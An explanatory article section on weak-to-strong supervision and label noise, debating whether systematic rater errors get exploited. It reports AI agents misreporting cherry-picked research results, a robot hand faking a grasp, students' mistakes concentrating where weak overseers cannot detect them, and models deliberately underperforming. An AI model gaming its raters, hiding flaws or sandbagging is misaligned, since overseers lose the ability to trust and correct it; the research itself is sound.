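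These studies all gave the agents a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The agents handled the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers firmly rejected both results. Among other failings, the agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as real findings. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and saw much the same problems when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. They plan to try newer models.

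*Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites the April experiment as an early stage of automation, in which agents optimize a measure and people judge whether the improvement is real or only exploits the measure. The paper predicts that agents will later invent measures like PGR themselves, so people would have to judge the measures as well as the results.

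## What the methods assume, and whether overseers' errors fit

Anthropic's agents could tell which of their methods worked because a server graded the results with clean labels. People who oversee a system on tasks that nobody can judge have no such check, so they have to trust what a method assumes about the errors in its labels. The table lists each method's assumptions, the extra knowledge it needs, and what goes wrong when the assumptions are false.

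| Method | What the supervisor provides | Assumption about the labels | Extra knowledge needed | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PU learning | Some confirmed positives and an unlabeled set | Confirmed positives are typical of all positives | Class prior | The classifier rejects kinds of positives that nobody confirmed |
| UU learning | Two unlabeled sets | The sets differ only in their share of positives | Both shares and the class prior | The risk estimate is wrong, however much data there is |
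| Complementary labels | One class that each example does not belong to | Every wrong class is equally likely to be named, and the true class never is | Random choice of question | With ten classes, each wrong label counts ninefold |
| Evaluation by specialists | A yes or no about the specialist's own field | Answers are correct, and each question belongs to one field | Random choice of specialist | Mistakes that specialists share with the system inflate its score |
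| Co-teaching | One label per example | Wrong labels are harder to learn than correct ones | Noise rate | The filter discards correct labels and keeps common mistakes |
| Forward correction | One label per example | Errors depend only on the true class | Anchor points or some clean labels | The cut-off between classes moves to the wrong place |
| Ignoring the errors | One label per example | The correct label is the most common one for every kind of example | Good pretrained features | The classifier learns the most common wrong label |
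| CleanRM | Ratings of single answers | Ratings carry some information about every answer | A few clean ratings | The reward model keeps any bias that the "clean" ratings share |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker model's labels | The student cannot easily reproduce the teacher's mistakes | A pretrained student | The student copies its teacher |

Each method replaces clean labels with knowledge about how labels go wrong. That knowledge can't come from the weak labels alone, because they fit more than one explanation.

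Some sources of this knowledge are more reliable than others. A hospital that picks specialists at random knows how it picked them, regardless of the AI system. An error rate measured on clean examples is reliable, but only for tasks where somebody can supply them. Anchor points and the small-loss rule rely on guesses about the data that nobody can confirm from the weak labels. In weak-to-strong training, much of the knowledge is in the student, the system that people are trying to oversee.

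### Do raters' errors cancel out?

Careless slips fit most of these assumptions well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects the errors that matter to be of another kind. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to think that advanced AI will be lethal, describes human raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". His argument runs as follows:

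1. Raters' mistakes follow patterns.
2. The best prediction of what raters will say includes those patterns.
3. A system that learns human feedback faithfully therefore learns the mistakes along with the preferences.
4. If the system then looks for the outputs with the highest predicted ratings, it will find the cases that people rate too highly.

Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly learning and perfectly maximizing human ratings would kill the people who give them.

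Because of the fourth step, even a small error rate may cause a large problem. Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's possible answers exploits a rater's mistake, and these answers score higher than any honest one. A model that gives one answer at random exploits the mistake 1 percent of the time. If developers generate 100 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, they keep an exploitative answer 63 percent of the time. With 500 answers, the figure is over 99 percent.

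*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue on the forum LessWrong, presents the opposing argument. Its optimist, Simplicia, points out that image classifiers can learn from data in which wrong labels far outnumber correct ones. She asks why biased human ratings wouldn't then cause "a small performance reduction, rather than ... death".

Her evidence comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added more and more images with random labels. On handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for every clean one, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, reached 91 percent accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a larger network reached 85 percent with 10 random labels for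 every clean one.

This works because random labels pull the network in every direction and roughly cancel out, leaving a weak signal from the correct ones. But the network needs more clean labels as the proportion of noisy ones grows. To reach 90 percent accuracy on the digits, it needed 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested biased errors by making some wrong labels more common than others, for instance by favoring the digits that a network most easily confuses. They used 20 noisy labels for every clean one, so about 14 percent of the labels for each digit were correct. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one.

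One commenter on the dialogue cited this result against Yudkowsky's argument, along with OpenAI's finding that stronger students kept improving on labels from the same teacher. The commenter later clarified that they took the evidence to show that systematic error is not obviously lethal, although labeling mistakes can still cause meaningful problems.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns questions on which most raters give the wrong answer. Another commenter replied that the digit experiment fits this argument, because the correct label was always at least as common as any wrong one. At the upper limit, where the correct label and a wrong one were equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90 percent to about 50, which is what guessing between the two would give.

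On such questions, asking more raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The table shows the chance that a majority picks the wrong one of two answers, if each rater decides independently.

| Number of raters | Each is wrong 40% of the time | Each is wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

High average accuracy can hide questions that most raters get wrong. Suppose 60 percent of raters choose the wrong answer on 5 percent of questions, and 90 percent of raters choose the right answer on the rest. Raters are then right 87.5 percent of the time on average, while a network that learns the majority's answer to every question is right 95 percent of the time. But the network is wrong about every question in that 5 percent, and if a large panel of the same raters grades it by majority vote, it will appear almost perfect.

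The correct label therefore has to be the most common one for each kind of question, not just over the whole dataset. In a simplified version of an example from another comment on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a deck of cards contains only 0s, and someone replaces a third of them with 1s. If the 1s are in random places, the best strategy for predicting the next card is always to guess 0, which is right for every card in the original deck. If the same number of 1s are instead placed at every third position, the best strategy is to follow that pattern, which is wrong for a third of the original deck.

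The first commenter also pointed out that a mistake people make often, but less than half the time, is regular and easy to describe too, yet it did little harm in the experiment. This is partly because the experiment counted only the network's top choice. If people label 20 percent of 1s as 7s, a well-trained network gives "7" a probability of about 20 percent for each 1 and still answers "1". A language model that draws its answers at random from these probabilities would be wrong about a fifth of the time.

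The two sides also interpret the OpenAI results differently. The critic estimated from the published graphs that a typical weak teacher was right on 60 percent of the language questions, and that its student agreed with it on about 90 percent of those and 70 percent of the rest. By these estimates, the student alone was wrong on 6 percent of all questions, and both models were wrong on 28 percent. The critic blamed the 28 percent on copying. But a student trained on clean labels would also have missed some of those questions, because hard questions are hard for both models, so the 28 percent is an upper limit on the harm from copying.

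### Learning the task or learning the rater

The argument about noise depends on what a network learns from human labels. The dialogue discusses a distinction that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew in 2015. A system that labels videos might learn what is in them, or it might learn what label a person would give. These lead to the same labels for ordinary videos, but they differ for a video that shows only the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple", because a person might label it an apple to get the money.

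Optimists think pretraining favors the first outcome, since the model already has a concept of an apple before it sees any labels. They add that developers limit how far training on ratings can move a language model from its pretrained state. Pessimists answer that pretraining on human writing also teaches a model a lot about how people misjudge things, which makes people's mistakes easier for the model to predict.

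Burns and colleagues' experiments support both views. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but students copied labels that were easy to predict. Experiments with small models as teachers can't show how easily a model will predict people's mistakes.

Ordinary testing may not reveal what a model has learned either. The discussion lists mistakes that raters could share without noticing:

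- Raters, developers and even experts may believe the same falsehood.
- Answers with detailed citations look good to raters who have no time to check them.
- Advice may work well at first and do harm years later, as leaded gasoline did.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that a reward model scored highly. As they let the model move further from its starting point, the predicted scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. This shows that a reward model's scores can be a misleading guide to what people prefer. The experiment can't show where people were wrong, because it used their preferences to judge the summaries. Measuring people's errors requires better labels than the ones used in training, as in the OpenAI experiment.

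The critics seem right about the noise experiments. Rolnick and colleagues chose their own error rates, let errors depend on an image's class but not on the individual image, and kept the correct label at least as common as any wrong one. Their results therefore give no reassurance about cases where most overseers make the same mistake. That alone doesn't establish Yudkowsky's conclusion, which also requires the system to find such mistakes and search hard for ways to exploit them. These mistakes were rare in crowdworkers' labels for CIFAR-10, but there is no comparable figure for work beyond the reviewers' own ability.

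### When the system affects its own labels

Rolnick and colleagues assume that wrong labels come from a random process, not an adversary. The methods in the first table treat error rates as facts about the labelers. These assumptions may not hold when people judge an AI system's answers, because training changes those answers, whereas the photographs of wolves that volunteers label stay the same.

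Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 800 are sound and 200 have a flaw. Reviewers approve all the sound ones and miss 10 percent of the flawed ones, so they approve 820. A researcher who knows the 10 percent figure can use it to work out that 80 percent of the programs are sound.

Now suppose that developers train the model on these approvals until it writes only the kinds of programs that passed. Of every 820 programs, 800 are sound and 20 have a flaw that reviewers don't see. The reviewers are no worse than before, but they now miss all of the flawed programs instead of 10 percent of them. They approve every program, so the same correction gives an estimate that 100 percent are sound. If hidden flaws also earned reward in some other way, such as by making programs faster, further training could make them much more common without changing the estimate.

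The model in this example needn't intend to deceive anyone. In 2017 Amodei and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that learned from human judgments to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Yudkowsky argues more generally in *AGI Ruin* that ratings are never a reliable measure of whether a system did what people wanted, because it can also earn high ratings by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the raters.

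Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, tested whether a student model's mistakes are concentrated where its teacher can't detect them. A weak model taught a stronger one to recognize which of two chatbot answers was less harmful. In some runs, the researchers added a conflicting goal, either by directly rewarding harmful choices or by also training the student on examples of helpful answers. The conflicting goal caused the student to get some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it.

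They then classed a question as "known" to a model if the model gave the right choice a probability above 75 percent. The "deception score" is the share of the new mistakes that are on questions known to the strong model but not to the weak one. If the conflict causes 100 new mistakes and 40 are on such questions, the score is 0.4.

Such mistakes appeared in almost all the experiments, and their share grew with the gap in ability between the two models. Putting a medium-sized model between teacher and student reduced that share somewhat. "Deception" is a strong word for this, because the score measures where the mistakes fall, not why they happen. Part of the growth may also arise because a stronger student knows more things that its teacher doesn't, so more of its mistakes would fall in that area even if they were spread at random. Whatever the cause, an overseer in the teacher's position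 can't correct mistakes on questions it doesn't understand.

A capable system might also do worse work than it can, and developers have since reported language models that quietly did so on some tasks. Weak labels are poorly suited to correcting this. If a teacher is right 70 percent of the time, a student that answers every question correctly agrees with only 70 percent of the labels, while one that copies the teacher agrees with all of them.

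Holding back could also distort the measure of success. Suppose the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 70, and the same model trained on clean labels scores 72 because it holds back there too. The performance gap recovered is then 10/12, or 0.83. If the model could have reached 90 percent, the true figure is 10/30, or 0.33. Training on clean labels should make holding back less likely because it penalizes every wrong answer, but only on the questions that people chose to label.

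Holding back would most harm methods that rely on the student's own predictions, such as OpenAI's confidence loss and the best of the agents' methods, because those predictions would no longer reflect what the student has learned.

### Paying for some clean labels

People can often get clean labels if they pay enough. An expert might spend weeks looking for security holes in one program, and the label would be expensive but probably correct. People then have to decide how to divide a budget between a few good labels and many cheap ones.

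Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this at EleutherAI in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using some of the same yes-or-no language tasks as Burns and colleagues. They priced a good label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents. The currency is imaginary, since the good labels they have in mind would cost far more. A model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the weak labels. The student, Llama 3 8B, trained first on the weak labels and then on the good ones.

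The table gives the best accuracy reached at each budget, averaged over three tasks. In the last column, the student also saw two weakly labeled examples in its prompt.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

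With a very small budget, it was best to buy only weak labels, because a few dozen good ones were too few to train on. With a very large budget, weak labels were a waste. In between, a mixture worked better than either kind alone. At $257, a mixture with 90 percent weak labels has about 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, with roughly half the money spent on each kind. Mallen and Belrose explain that the weak labels first move the student in the right direction, and the good labels improve it further once it has little more to learn from the weak ones.

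The confidence loss that worked so well for OpenAI's largest students did not help here. Giving the good labels to the examples the student was least certain about after the first stage helped a little at $257, where it raised accuracy from 77 to 79 percent.

Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 or 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 percent with about ten, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts. These are old models, and the service may have had other advantages, but the trend is encouraging for oversight. If the knowledge is already in the model, people may need only enough good labels to specify the question.

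In later work, small clean sets also went a long way for Dawei Zhu's translation models and for CleanRM.

Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that they did not test whether any mixture could produce answers that are more than 99 percent reliable, and that their tasks may not resemble work that challenges human experts. Overseers would need that reliability most when looking for rare and serious failures, which a small clean set can easily miss. If most raters get the same 5 percent of questions wrong, 200 randomly chosen clean labels will include about ten of those questions, enough to show that there is a problem. If the shared mistake affects 1 question in 1,000, the chance that the 200 labels include even one is 18 percent.

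Using the good labels where the model is uncertain would only partly solve this. It would tend to find questions on which raters split 60 to 40, because a model trained on their answers would be uncertain too. It would miss questions on which 95 percent of raters make the same mistake, because the model would be confident in the wrong answer.
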